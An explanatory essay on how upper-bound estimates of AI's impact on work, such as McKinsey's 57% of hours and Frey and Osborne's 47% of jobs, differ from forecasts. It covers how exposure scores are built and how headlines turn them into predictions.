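# Why upper-bound estimates of AI's impact get read as forecasts, and how to read and report them

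## What an upper-bound estimate says, and what a forecast says

An upper-bound estimate of AI's impact gives the most that could happen under stated conditions, such as every employer adopting a given technology. A forecast states what someone expects to happen by a given date, with a probability or a range, and can later be checked against what happened. Many of the best-known numbers about AI are upper-bound estimates, such as the share of work hours that software could take over, the money a government could save, or the revenue a market could generate. Politicians, investors and journalists often repeat them as forecasts, and a minister or fund manager who does so may plan around an outcome nobody predicted.

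*Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), a report from the consultancy McKinsey's research arm, the McKinsey Global Institute, estimates that AI could automate about 57% of work hours in the United States. As a statement about technology, this means that existing machines and software, including some that have only worked in a laboratory, have the abilities needed for activities that fill more than half of paid hours. Lichtenberg (2025) gave this interpretation in *McKinsey explains why AI won’t take your job*, an article in the business magazine Fortune. As a prediction about jobs, the estimate would mean that about half of them will disappear. The percentage alone doesn't support that prediction, because half of all hours could as easily be half of every job as all of every second job. Yee and colleagues also stated that they were not forecasting job losses and that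 adoption might take decades.

People still read upper-bound estimates as forecasts. Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear that a job is "80% exposed" to AI picture 80% of it disappearing, and mentions proposals for a moratorium on the word "exposure".

### One small office, several numbers

A made-up example shows how much the quantities differ. An office has three people who manage rented flats. Together they work 100 hours a week, each hour costs the owner $40, and the country has 10,000 offices like theirs. The technology is the same in every row of the table except the last, which is set two years ahead.

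| Quantity | Meaning | Figure for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Technical potential | The share of work that a given technology could do, leaving aside cost, regulation and willingness to adopt | 60 hours a week |
| Economic potential | The part of technical potential that would be worth its cost to adopt | 25 hours a week |
| Adoption by a date | The work for which people use the technology at a stated time | 15 hours a week in December 2026 |
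| Realised effect | The change in output, cost or employment that someone has measured after adoption | 5 hours a week saved, payroll unchanged |
| Full-adoption scenario | A calculation of costs or benefits as if every organisation concerned used the technology | $124,800 a year here, about $1.25 billion for all 10,000 offices |
| Total addressable market (TAM) | The yearly revenue a company would have if it won every possible customer | $24 million, at $2,400 an office |
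| Forecast | What someone expects by a date, with a probability or range | An 80% chance that AI saves 5 to 15 hours a week in December 2028, going by the time sheets |

The figure drops from 60 hours to 25 because, for the other 35 hours, licences, setup and checking would cost more than the time is worth. Real gaps of this kind can be wide. *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024) set out a way to measure them for computer vision, the software that interprets images, on the grounds that earlier research on AI's overall potential could not predict the pace of automation. *How many jobs will AI eliminate?* (Candelon, Zuluaga Martínez and Cavin, 2025) cites an estimate by MIT economists that 36% of US private-sector jobs had at least one task that computer vision could automate, but that automation made business sense for only 8%.

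Economic potential can also change while the technology's abilities stay the same. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, calculated that firms acting individually would find it worthwhile to automate work worth about 11% of the pay attached to tasks that computer vision could affect. The share rises sharply when a single service spreads its development cost over every firm with the same task. In their model, firms often do best to automate a task only partly, because going from good to near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than reaching good accuracy. If a vendor built one product for all 10,000 letting offices, the 25 hours might rise to 40 without any advance in AI.

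Using AI on 15 hours of work saves fewer than 15 hours, because someone still has to read the drafts and correct the invoices. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) found that US workers who used generative AI reported saving 5.4% of their hours in the week before a November 2024 survey. Across the whole workforce, including non-users, that suggests a productivity gain of 1.1%. The survey is now two years old and relies on workers' own reports, but its estimates are the kind that belong in the "realised effect" row. The office's payroll has not changed, because the staff spend their five freed hours on tenants' calls. The owner therefore has no cashable saving, meaning one that reduces spending rather than freeing staff time for other work.

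The two large sums of money leave all of this out. The $124,800 is 60 hours at $40 for 52 weeks, with nothing subtracted for software, checking or reluctance. *New work, new world* (2026), by the professional services company Cognizant, does similar arithmetic for the United States. It multiplies employment by median pay, applies a score for how much of the work AI could do or assist, and arrives at $4.5 trillion, assuming that tasks would "shift seamlessly to AI". The TAM in the table is 52 times smaller than the full-adoption figure because it counts what customers would pay a vendor, regardless of how much they gain from the purchase.

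Exposure is a score for how far AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. A common test, used by Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), is whether AI could at least halve the time a task takes at equal quality. By that test, a fully exposed task may still need half its old hours, and their paper, *Who Counts as Exposed?*, states that exposure is not displacement, adoption or a wage forecast. Observed exposure also counts whether people are using AI for those tasks, and it tends to be much lower. *Anthropic just mapped out which jobs AI could potentially replace* (Angelo, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found actual adoption to be a fraction of what the tools can do.

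### What makes a claim a forecast

By 2030 the office might be saving two hours a week or fifty, and neither result would refute the statement that today's AI could do 60 of its hours. A trial of the software on the office's own tasks could refute it, but no employment statistic could. Events can refute the forecast in the table, because it has a date and a range with a probability attached, and the time sheets will show whether the hours saved fell within that range.

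Bold claims about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts", write Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, who collect such forecasts every month from 339 experts. The panel's median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, specified in advance that the forecast would be judged against a future edition of a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study selected by an appointed group of experts. The wording appears on Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, a prediction-market page where traders bet on the same question. In one snapshot, their bets implied a 16% chance of a share between 10% and 15%, and a 4% chance of a share below 5%. The St. Louis Fed's *Real-Time Population Survey* already has a quarterly series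 on AI-assisted work hours, so readers can check how the forecast is faring before 2030.

The panel's 18% and McKinsey's "over half" could both be correct. The panel estimated how much work AI will assist, while McKinsey estimated how much work technology could automate.

An estimate needs more than a date to be a forecast. Yee and colleagues also estimate that the work of AI-powered agents and robots could be worth about $2.9 trillion a year to the United States by 2030, in what they call a midpoint adoption scenario. Without a probability for that scenario, a reader cannot tell whether they expect that value or only consider it reachable.

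Conditional forecasts resemble upper-bound estimates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares the expectations of five groups, including academic economists, AI company employees and the general public. The median respondent in each group expected annual economic growth of 2.5%, against 2.0% in typical medium-run baseline forecasts. The researchers also asked for forecasts that assume "rapid" AI progress, which can be checked only if progress turns out to be rapid. An upper-bound estimate is conditional too, for example on everyone adopting AI, but nobody has estimated how likely that condition is.

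### A bound for one technology

In mathematics, a quantity cannot exceed its upper bound. An upper-bound estimate of AI's impact is a limit only for the technology the raters had in mind, and it is only as reliable as their judgment of that technology. McKinsey's headline share is the lower of two shares from the same set of expert estimates; the other, from the early scenario, is 65%.

Estimates of what AI can do can rise quickly as the technology changes, as Cognizant's ratings show. In 2023 the company rated 18,000 work tasks and projected the ratings to 2032. When it rated the tasks again in 2026, the share it considered fully automatable had risen from 1% to 10%, close to the 12% projected for 2032. The share that AI could partly or mostly assist had risen from 15% to nearly 40%, already past the projected 31%. The exposure score for lawyers rose from 9% to 63%. These are one company's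 ratings, made first by an AI model and then reviewed by people, so part of the rise may come from a change of rater, but that alone probably doesn't explain a jump as large as the lawyers'. Anyone who had treated the lawyers' 2023 score as a ceiling for 2026 would have badly underestimated what AI could do in legal work.

Cognizant's own text describes the scores as a "theoretical maximum", yet also states that what it had projected for 2032 "is happening now". Rated capability had risen by 2026, but that is not the same as a change in people's jobs. In *Fortune 500 firm updates AI price tag to $4.5 trillion* (Angelo, 2026), Matt Sigelman of the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market think tank, was more cautious and expected some of the disruption to take much longer than people assume.

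The letting office could make both mistakes with a single number. Suppose a consultant had told the owner in 2023 that AI could do 20 of the 100 hours. Cutting 20 hours from the 2024 rota would have left the office short of staff, while treating 20 as the limit for the decade would have left the owner unprepared for 2026, when the figure was 60. Mouchel and colleagues point out that in 2026 economists were still using exposure scores from 2023 to analyse employment. In a companion paper, *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue for regular re-measurement, partly because an off-the-shelf AI agent may now be able to do tasks that once required custom-built software.

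Even if the technology stays the same, the bound applies to hours of existing work and does not limit how many jobs could be lost or gained. Candelon and colleagues cite a 2013 Oxford report that classed nearly half of US employment as "potentially automatable" within a decade or two. Ten years later, the country had 17 million more jobs. They also cite the economist James Bessen's research on textiles, steel and cars, where automation cut prices so much that demand soared and the industries hired for decades. The calculation also leaves out new kinds of work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that a high score does not show whether an occupation will vanish or change, or whether its workers will need retraining.

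### What potential figures are good for, and who makes them

An employment agency doesn't need a forecast to decide which occupations to watch, because their order by exposure score would be the same even if every score were double what it should be. A review from the think tank Brookings describes how researchers combine such scores with geographic and demographic data to find the places and groups that AI might affect most, and how others compare employment trends in high-exposure and low-exposure occupations. The order is still open to dispute, because several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use, and exposure measures disagree with one another. A ranking deserves more trust when more than one measure supports it.

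Upper-bound estimates can also reveal exposure that current statistics miss. In *The Iceberg Index*, Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) estimated that AI could technically perform skills worth 11.7% of US wages, about $1.2 trillion, compared with 2.2% in the computing and technology occupations where adoption was already visible. Much of the 11.7% was in administrative, financial and professional work, spread across every state, so a state government that watched only its technology sector would have missed it. The team, which included members from the North Carolina legislature and Utah's Office of AI Policy, compares the index to a map of earthquake risk zones, which shows exposure without predicting when an earthquake will happen.

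The comparison suits planning for extreme cases, such as how many people a retraining scheme might have to take in if AI were adopted very widely. Its weakness is that AI changes much more between surveys than geological faults do, so a planner who wants the worst case for 2030 has to allow for systems better than the ones in the index.

Academics at MIT and elsewhere build many of the scores, and the OECD, the International Labour Organization, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Economic Forum all rely on such measures. The IMF has called 40% of jobs worldwide exposed, and the bank Goldman Sachs has put 300 million at risk of being "lost or degraded". Consultancies, governments and AI companies publish their own figures. They all have a good reason to start with potential, because they can rate what software does today, but nobody yet knows how fast firms will adopt it or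 how demand will respond to lower prices. Consultancies and AI companies also sell products and services that large estimates make more attractive, so their assumptions deserve a close reading, though McKinsey and Cognizant both published the caveats.

Candelon and colleagues think policymakers are often the main audience for exposure studies. Firms also use these studies to plan their workforces, and investors and reporters cite the totals. Mouchel and colleagues warn that many of these users cannot check the models or methods behind the numbers they quote.

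## Finding out what an exposure percentage counts

Most exposure percentages come from the same procedure, so a reader who knows its steps can tell what to look for in a report's methods section.

1. The analysts list each occupation's tasks. Most take them from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Version 30.2 has 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task.
2. People or AI models rate each task for whether AI could do it, or could cut the time it takes by some fixed amount.
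3. The analysts turn the ratings into numbers, for example 1 for a task that AI could speed up now, 0 for a task that it couldn't, and something in between for doubtful cases.
4. They weight the tasks and add them up, which gives each occupation a score between 0% and 100%.
5. They draw a line, often at 50%, and count everyone who works in an occupation above it as an exposed worker.

In the basic procedure, raters read a short description of the task and make a judgment. Nobody times the task with AI and without it.

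### The 2023 rubric

Most later work copies or reuses the exposure test from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The test, described earlier, is whether a person with access to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that runs ChatGPT, could do a task in half the time at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if whoever received the work wouldn't notice or care that an LLM had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop, and a model that could take in about 2,000 words and knew no facts from the past year. They gave each task one of four labels.

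| Label | Meaning | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0, no exposure | The LLM can't halve the time, or the task needs a lot of contact in person | Repairing products that failed an inspection |
| E1, direct exposure | The LLM alone can halve the time | Translating, summarising a medium-length document, writing code |
| E2, exposure through added software | The LLM alone may not halve the time, but raters can easily imagine software built on it that would | Searching an organisation's own files, summarising longer documents |
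| E3, exposure with images | The LLM together with a system that views and creates images saves significant time | Reading text from PDFs, editing pictures |

The researchers merged E3 into E2 for their analysis. E2 is a generous category. In one of the rubric's examples, negotiating a contract is E2 because each side could write down its position and let an LLM settle the dispute, though according to the accompanying note, many people would have to agree to work that way. Prescribing allergy medicine is also E2, although a person must make the final decision.

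Eloundou's team then scored occupations with three weightings. Alpha (α) counts only E1 tasks, and they expected it to be a lower bound. Zeta (ζ) counts E1 and E2 tasks in full, as an upper bound. Beta (β) counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks at half, to allow for the extra investment that new software needs. For most occupation scores, tasks labeled "core" in O\*NET counted twice as much as those labeled "supplemental".

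The best-known results use β. About 80% of US workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. The second figure is 3% with α and 49% with ζ. So the 19% that people quote as a ceiling is an intermediate estimate, between a floor of 3% and a ceiling of 49%.

The percentage isn't quite a count of tasks either, because β counts each E2 task as half. An occupation with ten tasks has a β of 50% if five are E1 and five are E0, or if all ten are E2. In the first case, a chat window would already halve the time for five of the tasks. In the second, a chat window wouldn't halve the time for any of them, but the right software would for all ten.

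The authors labelled the activities that clearly needed physical work. The rest were rated by people who had reviewed the output of OpenAI's models, and who knew LLMs well but mostly didn't know which occupation an activity belonged to. An early version of GPT-4 rated the tasks separately. The human and GPT-4 ratings both put average direct exposure at about 14% of an occupation's tasks, but the correlation between their direct-exposure ratings was only about 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match. People rated interpreters and translators as the most exposed, at 76.5%, while GPT-4 put mathematicians first, at 100%. When exposure through added software was counted in full, people rated 15 occupations as completely exposed and GPT-4 rated 86 that way.

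Eloundou's team called the 50% time saving "somewhat arbitrary" and guessed that real savings would be smaller. They didn't predict when anyone would adopt the technology, and their measure doesn't separate tasks where AI helps a worker from tasks where it replaces one.

The exposure scores are judgments from 2023, when the models publicly available for rating were from the GPT-3.5 family. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) describe the scores as a central input to the debate on the future of work, and argue that their limitations have grown as people applied them to times and places outside the original study. A 2026 article that reports 19% may be repeating a judgment about software that few people still use.

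### Ten tasks in a letting office

Suppose the letting agents in the earlier example have ten tasks, and a rater labels each task using the 2023 rubric. The labels and time shares are invented.

| Task | Label | O\*NET type | Share of working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tenants' emails | E1 | Core | 15% |
| Write advertisements | E1 | Supplemental | 4% |
| Summarise inspection notes for landlords | E1 | Supplemental | 4% |
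| Translate notices | E1 | Supplemental | 2% |
| Check applicants against the firm's records | E2 | Core | 12% |
| Find overdue rents in the accounts and send reminders | E2 | Core | 12% |
| Edit photographs of flats | E3 | Supplemental | 6% |
| Show flats to applicants | E0 | Core | 20% |
| Inspect flats and hand over keys | E0 | Core | 15% |
| Meet contractors at the flat | E0 | Core | 10% |

The agents' exposure score depends on how the analyst weights the tasks and how much credit the E2 and E3 tasks get.

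| Weighting of tasks | No credit for added software (α) | Half credit (β) | Full credit (ζ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equal | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Core tasks count double | 31% | 47% | 63% |
| By share of working time | 25% | 40% | 55% |

Every cell uses the same work, software and labels. If 10,000 offices have three agents each, and the cutoff for counting an occupation as exposed is 50%, all 30,000 agents count among the country's exposed workers under four of the nine scores, and none do under the other five. With a cutoff of 35%, they all count under seven of the nine. Every agent receives the occupation's score, even one who spends all week showing flats, so the count includes either all of them or none.

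The bottom row is the right one for a claim about hours. Task counts can be badly misleading. Eloundou and colleagues admit that theirs gave barbers a fairly high score, presumably because cutting hair fills only a few lines of a barber's task list. Even the bottom row doesn't measure time saved. If AI halves the time on every exposed task, 25% exposure shortens the week by 12.5%, and 55% exposure shortens it by 27.5% once someone has built all the software. Half is the minimum time saving for an exposed task under the rubric, so the total could be larger. At that minimum, the agents' top score of 70% corresponds to a week about a quarter shorter.

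### When a different model does the rating

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the 2023 rubric and identical task descriptions. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and agreement on the labels was as low as 57%.

Accounts of the study differ on what the 14% and 51% are percentages of. *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, an article from Yin's university, Northwestern, says they are shares of the average job's tasks, and that the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), an IZA World of Labor opinion piece by Yin, who co-wrote the study, says 14% to 51% of occupations have "high direct exposure". The first account is almost certainly right, because the paper's abstract reports a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure and 51 is about 3.6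 times 14.

Exposure scores for a single occupation can differ widely between models. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed according to GPT-4, just over 50% according to GPT-5 and 80% according to Claude. Claude also gave high scores to chief executives and factory supervisors, on the assumption that AI can manage people, while Gemini gave the same jobs very low scores. Both sets of scores are defensible, and they probably measure different things.

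The choice of model also affects research on employment. Yin and colleagues repeated a standard comparison of employment changes in more exposed and less exposed places, using each model's scores in turn. At the county level, the effect was negative and statistically significant with one model's scores, but positive and not significant with another's. The opinion piece describes this as a prediction of losses under one model and gains under another, which overstates the second result. But an analyst who used only one set of scores could not have known that the finding depended on it.

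Part of the rise in exposure scores since GPT-4 may be real, because newer models were trained on text about newer capabilities. But nobody can separate this from a change in how the models apply the rubric. Yin and colleagues therefore warn against updating exposure scores by running the old rubric through a new model, and recommend that researchers report results from several models.

A single model can also give inconsistent labels. In a May 2026 position paper, Mouchel and colleagues changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and more than 20% of the labels changed.

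Scores from different models don't always differ this much. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different rubric, which rates how feasible it is to train AI on a task by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Scores from three recent models, each from a different company, correlated at about 0.97, though their averages ranged from 29 to 33 on the index. This suggests that the wording of the question matters a lot, and that rankings may be steadier than score levels. The agreement doesn't show that the scores are right, since all three models could make the same mistakes.

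### Credit for software that nobody has built

The open index that Mouchel and colleagues published later in 2026 rates the O\*NET tasks with seven models that anyone can download. Its ratings differ most from the 2023 scores in the E2 and E3 labels. GPT-4 had given one of those labels to 41.4% of tasks, while the seven models, which were also given evidence about current AI, did so for only 12% to 24%. Six of the seven labeled more tasks as directly exposed than GPT-4 had.

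Which index looks more alarming therefore depends on how much a speed-up that needs further software adds to a task's score. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations that score above 50%. The last column uses the new ratings, adjusted to match recorded use of Anthropic's Claude more closely.

| Credit for E2 and E3 tasks | 2023 ratings | 2026 ratings | 2026 ratings, adjusted to Claude use |
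|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| Half | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| Full | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Both 2026 versions show more exposed workers than the 2023 ratings with no credit, but far fewer with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues regard the amount of credit as a choice that no data can settle. That seems right for a single number, but the purpose of the estimate can determine how much credit to give. No credit is right for estimating what a worker with a standard AI subscription could do today, and full credit is right for estimating a ceiling. Half credit is the usual default, but it measures neither.

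The half-credit figure of 36.2 million is 27.7% of workers, well above the 19% in the original paper. Some of the difference is probably because this comparison uses GPT-4's labels, which were higher than the human ones.

Exposure scores for some individual occupations also changed a lot. In the adjusted version, court reporters fell from 96% to 21% and general paediatricians from 48% to 5%, while paralegals rose from 53% to 86%. One reason may be a new rule that labels each task by its most time-consuming part, so a quick written note no longer makes a physical examination count as exposed. The share of workers in occupations above the 50% line fell from 4.7% to 0.5% among the lowest-paid fifth and rose from 34.2% to 38.4% among the highest-paid fifth. A retraining fund that followed the adjusted index would therefore send more of its money to well-paid workers.

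### Evidence of capability or evidence of use

A model's opinion alone is an unsteady basis for a score. In a position paper, Mouchel and colleagues argue for using documented evidence of what AI can do. Their system finds news reports and research abstracts relevant to each task, gives them to the rating model along with survey data on working conditions, and keeps the model's reasons so that others can inspect them. When the model had this material, changing its temperature altered fewer than 1.6% of labels. Where the labels with and without evidence differed, AI judges and human annotators preferred the evidence-based one in over 72% of cases.

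The same team's later results weaken the argument somewhat. Adding evidence and the instructions that came with it lowered the average task score from 0.465 to 0.311, but the models ranked tasks about as well without the evidence. The team also did not count the preference tests it ran while developing the index as evidence, because those tests used curated sets of tasks. News covers offices much better than building sites, so a low score for physical work may only reflect a lack of coverage.

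Scores based on usage avoid guesswork about what AI could do, but they reflect the habits of one company's customers. A lawyer's use of a specialist legal product, for example, doesn't appear in Claude's logs. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, found that switching the platform behind the scores changed the estimated employment effect by a factor of 1.9, and that the consumer and business channels of a single vendor gave effects with opposite signs. Anthropic's measure of observed exposure is also limited as a check on the 2023 ratings, because it counts use only for tasks those ratings already classed as exposed.

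A survey can avoid the platform problem. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked a nationally representative sample of US workers how they use generative AI. Exposure scores explained some of the variation in adoption across occupations and tasks, "but far from all" of it. Within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of workers used generative AI, so people who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use it.

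Mouchel and colleagues treat usage data as a complement to capability ratings, not a substitute. For upper-bound estimates, that is the stronger position, because a record of what people did with AI can't show what they could have done with it. The Financial Times notes that GPT-4's old scores match measured use better than the newer models' scores do. GPT-4's scores might be more accurate, or use might only now be catching up with what AI could do in 2023, in which case the newer scores may fit usage in 2028.

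### The ILO's warning

*Workers’ exposure to AI*, a February 2026 brief from the International Labour Organization, states that exposure measures "should not be used to forecast job losses". These measures leave out wages, the cost of adoption and the extra demand that lower prices can create. Most rely on American task lists, although the same job title can involve quite different work in another country.

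An exposure percentage can also understate the risk to jobs. Typewriter mechanics lost their trade because offices stopped using typewriters, even though no machine could ever repair one. Someone rating the mechanics' work task by task would have classed them as safe.

The brief also finds that indices differ on whose jobs are exposed. Frey and Osborne's scores, which predate generative AI, correlate with wages at −0.56, while those of Eloundou and colleagues correlate at +0.42. A labour ministry would direct its help to low-paid workers if it used the first index and to better-paid workers if it used the second. The ILO recommends treating the scores as an early warning that an occupation's tasks may change, and reading them alongside labour-force surveys and adoption data.

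Even the ILO brief rewords the 2023 rubric. It says Eloundou's team asked ChatGPT whether it could perform tasks "at least as well as a human" in half the time. The team had asked both people and GPT-4 whether a worker with access to an LLM could finish in half the time. The ILO's wording therefore describes an AI doing the task instead of a person doing it faster with an AI's help.

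## Tracing a figure back from the headline to the report

The ILO changed one detail of the 2023 test, namely who does the task. Changes just as small can turn an upper-bound estimate into a forecast. To find them, a reader can compare the headline with the sentence in the original report where the number first appears, checking what the number counts, the verb, the date and the conditions. The notes under the charts and at the back are worth reading too, because analysts often put their assumptions there.

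Suppose a consultant writes that today's software could, in theory, do the work that takes up 60% of letting agents' hours, and that in a middle scenario the software would be worth $1 million a year to a chain of offices. The table shows how later writers might change those statements.

| Change | New wording | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A condition disappears | Software can do 60% of letting agents' hours | "In theory" had set aside cost, law and reluctance |
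| The unit changes | Software could do 60% of letting agents' jobs | Hours spread over every agent become whole jobs |
| The verb changes | Software could replace 60% of letting agents' hours | Agents may keep the hours and do other work in them |
| A date appears | Software could do 60% of letting agents' hours by 2030 | A statement about today's software becomes one about the pace of adoption |
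| "Could" becomes "will" | Software will do 60% of letting agents' hours | A possibility becomes a prediction |
| The place in the range changes | Software could be worth up to $1 million | A middle scenario becomes a maximum |
| A later account replaces the original | 60%, according to a newspaper | The reader inherits every earlier change |

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

The best-known case is the Oxford study that Candelon and colleagues cite, *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013). It estimated that about 47% of US employment was at risk of computerisation, meaning that computer-controlled equipment could take over those jobs.

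They started with 70 occupations whose prospects they felt sure about. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the O\*NET description of each one and asked whether the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do the work. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought equipment could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. They also chose nine O\*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and persuasion, to represent what computers were bad at.

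Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the 1s and 0s from the nine ratings. The classifier gave each of 702 occupations a score *f* and converted it into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)). A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of about 0.85 gives 70%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability was above 70%. High-risk occupations accounted for 47% of US employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and low-risk ones for 33%. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many employers would buy the equipment.

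When the researchers trained the classifier on half of their 70 labels and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong. Coelli and Borland (2019), economists at the University of Melbourne, doubted several of them in *Behind the headline number*. For instance, the researchers had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, though the O\*NET tasks for those jobs include interviewing workers and advising managers. Coelli and Borland also objected to the assumption that enough data would be available, since collecting information is a large part of many skilled jobs.

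They then moved the 70% cutoff and, using slightly different employment data, found a high-risk share of 64% at a cutoff of 50% and 31% at a cutoff of 90%. Nothing in the method makes 70% the right choice, so the famous number could easily have been about a third larger or smaller.

### From "perhaps a decade or two" to a deadline

Frey and Osborne described the high-risk jobs as "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", and listed what they had left out, including wages, the price of equipment, regulation and political resistance.

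Later accounts were firmer. The New Statesman, a British magazine, reported a "startling prediction" that 47% of American jobs would be at risk by the 2030s. *Oops*, a 2022 article from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, said 47% of jobs "would likely be eliminated" over 20 years. Even Coelli and Borland, who quote the original disclaimers, give the timeframe as "the next 10 to 20 years", so a writer who takes the 47% from their abstract will pass on a more definite timeframe than Frey and Osborne gave.

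According to the New Statesman, Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers and the Bank of England both adopted the study's method, and one of the main designers of Finland's basic income trial cited the study. Coelli and Borland list researchers who applied its occupation probabilities to Australia, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa and other countries, and a World Bank report that did so for 40 developing countries. These national figures can't confirm one another, because they all depend on the same 70 labels.

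In a 2020 interview with the New Statesman, Frey worried that people had misunderstood the study. Frey said that jobs at higher risk of automation will not necessarily be automated, because that also depends on how keen businesses are to automate and on social, political and economic factors that are hard to predict. Yet in the same interview Frey called the study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

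The paper, too, is partly a forecast. Its abstract gives the 47% without the disclaimer or the loose time horizon. In the introduction, Frey and Osborne say they will argue that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". In the results, they suggest treating the probabilities as a rough timeline, on which "high probability occupations are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". That is a vague forecast, so journalists had good grounds for calling the study a prediction. They added a firmer date and, in some versions, the claim that the jobs would disappear.

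### Why other studies found 9% or 10%

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same probability of automation. Melanie Arntz and two colleagues argued that people with the same job title do different work. They used a survey in which individual US workers reported their tasks, estimated how those tasks related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities, and calculated a separate probability for each worker. Coelli and Borland report that, by this method, only 9% of US jobs were at risk. The OECD also allowed for differences within occupations, and in 2018 it estimated that 10% of US jobs and 12% of UK jobs were at high risk.

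In the letting office, this can lower the total. If letting agents as an occupation scored 75%, all three agents would count as high-risk. If each agent were scored separately, the one who answers emails all day might score 90%, while the one who shows flats and the one who negotiates with landlords might each score 65%, so only one of the three would count.

But that may not be the main reason for the gap. The survey data sorted workers into just 39 broad occupation groups, and Coelli and Borland think most of the gap arises because such broad groups hide how much occupations differ. Frey similarly complained that the OECD had not published a single plot showing that variation within occupations explained its lower result. The 9% is therefore not simply a corrected version of the 47%. The lower estimates also don't test whether the 70 labels were right, because Arntz's team built on Frey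 and Osborne's probabilities and the OECD used Frey and Osborne's training data.

### Testing the 47% as a forecast

Frey and Osborne had disclaimed any forecast of total employment, so Coelli and Borland used a fairer test: whether employment grew more slowly in occupations with higher automation probabilities. They compared 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4% in the high-risk occupations and 10.9% in the others, a difference that could be due to chance. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of two groups, moving from 0% to 100% was associated with about 6.6 percentage points less growth. This result was statistically significant, but the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth between occupations.

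Economists already sorted jobs more simply, by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual. Once Coelli and Borland accounted for those categories, the probabilities added no detectable explanatory power. Routine office and sales work had grown by about 1%, and the other groups by 11% to 12%. Some individual misses were large. Frey and Osborne had classed personal care aides as high-risk, but the number of aides nearly doubled, from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

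ITIF ran a rougher check with data up to the end of 2021 and found a correlation of 0.26 between an occupation's risk score and its later job losses. ITIF calls this correlation negative, which would mean that riskier occupations lost fewer jobs, but its explanation makes clear that they tended to do slightly worse. The risk score accounts for about 7% of the variation in job losses. ITIF also pointed to two of the 702 occupations, which are too few to prove much. Employment of insurance underwriters, whom it names as the occupation at highest risk, had grown by 16.4%, while employment of recreational therapists, at the lowest risk, had shrunk by 8.9%.

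The think tank favours automation. It blames the study for a "techno panic" and, beside the text, recommends its own article, "All Automation Is Good Automation". It wrote that it hoped the predictions would prove more accurate over the next 11 years because productivity needed the help. Despite this bias, its finding of a weak relationship deserves some trust because Coelli and Borland also found one using a more careful method.

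ITIF's other argument, that the US economy had added 16 million jobs since 2013, does not refute the 47%, because total employment can grow if employers don't buy the equipment that could do half of the work. The two tests do count against the ranking, which poorly predicted where jobs would grow or shrink in the following years.

Both tests also end before generative AI was in wide use, and the second of Frey and Osborne's two decades runs until 2033. Frey and Osborne also erred on the low side. They put lawyers in the low-risk group because legal work needs creative and social intelligence, which they expected computers to struggle with for decades. Cognizant's 2026 exposure score for lawyers was 63%.

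### McKinsey's 57%

The McKinsey report from November 2025 displayed its warning much more prominently, in the first paragraph of the summary, where Yee and colleagues wrote that the estimate was "not a forecast of job losses". They estimated that software agents could do 44% of US work hours and robots another 13%, for a total of 57%. These are shares of hours, and the report gives no date for any of them.

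Several headlines changed the unit from hours to jobs, including HRreview's *AI could replace half of jobs, report warns* and eWeek's *AI Could Automate Half of US Jobs*. Workplace Insight's *AI and robotics could replace as many as 40 percent* used another figure from the report. Yee and colleagues had put about 40% of US jobs in the occupations with the highest potential for automation, but they didn't say that machines could take over all of those jobs. They expected people in those occupations to keep guiding, supervising and checking the work.

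NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours* (2025) still refers to hours but changes "automate" to "replace". The web address of a Robotics and Automation News article refers to jobs instead of hours and includes the year 2030, although the article itself repeats McKinsey's caveats at length.

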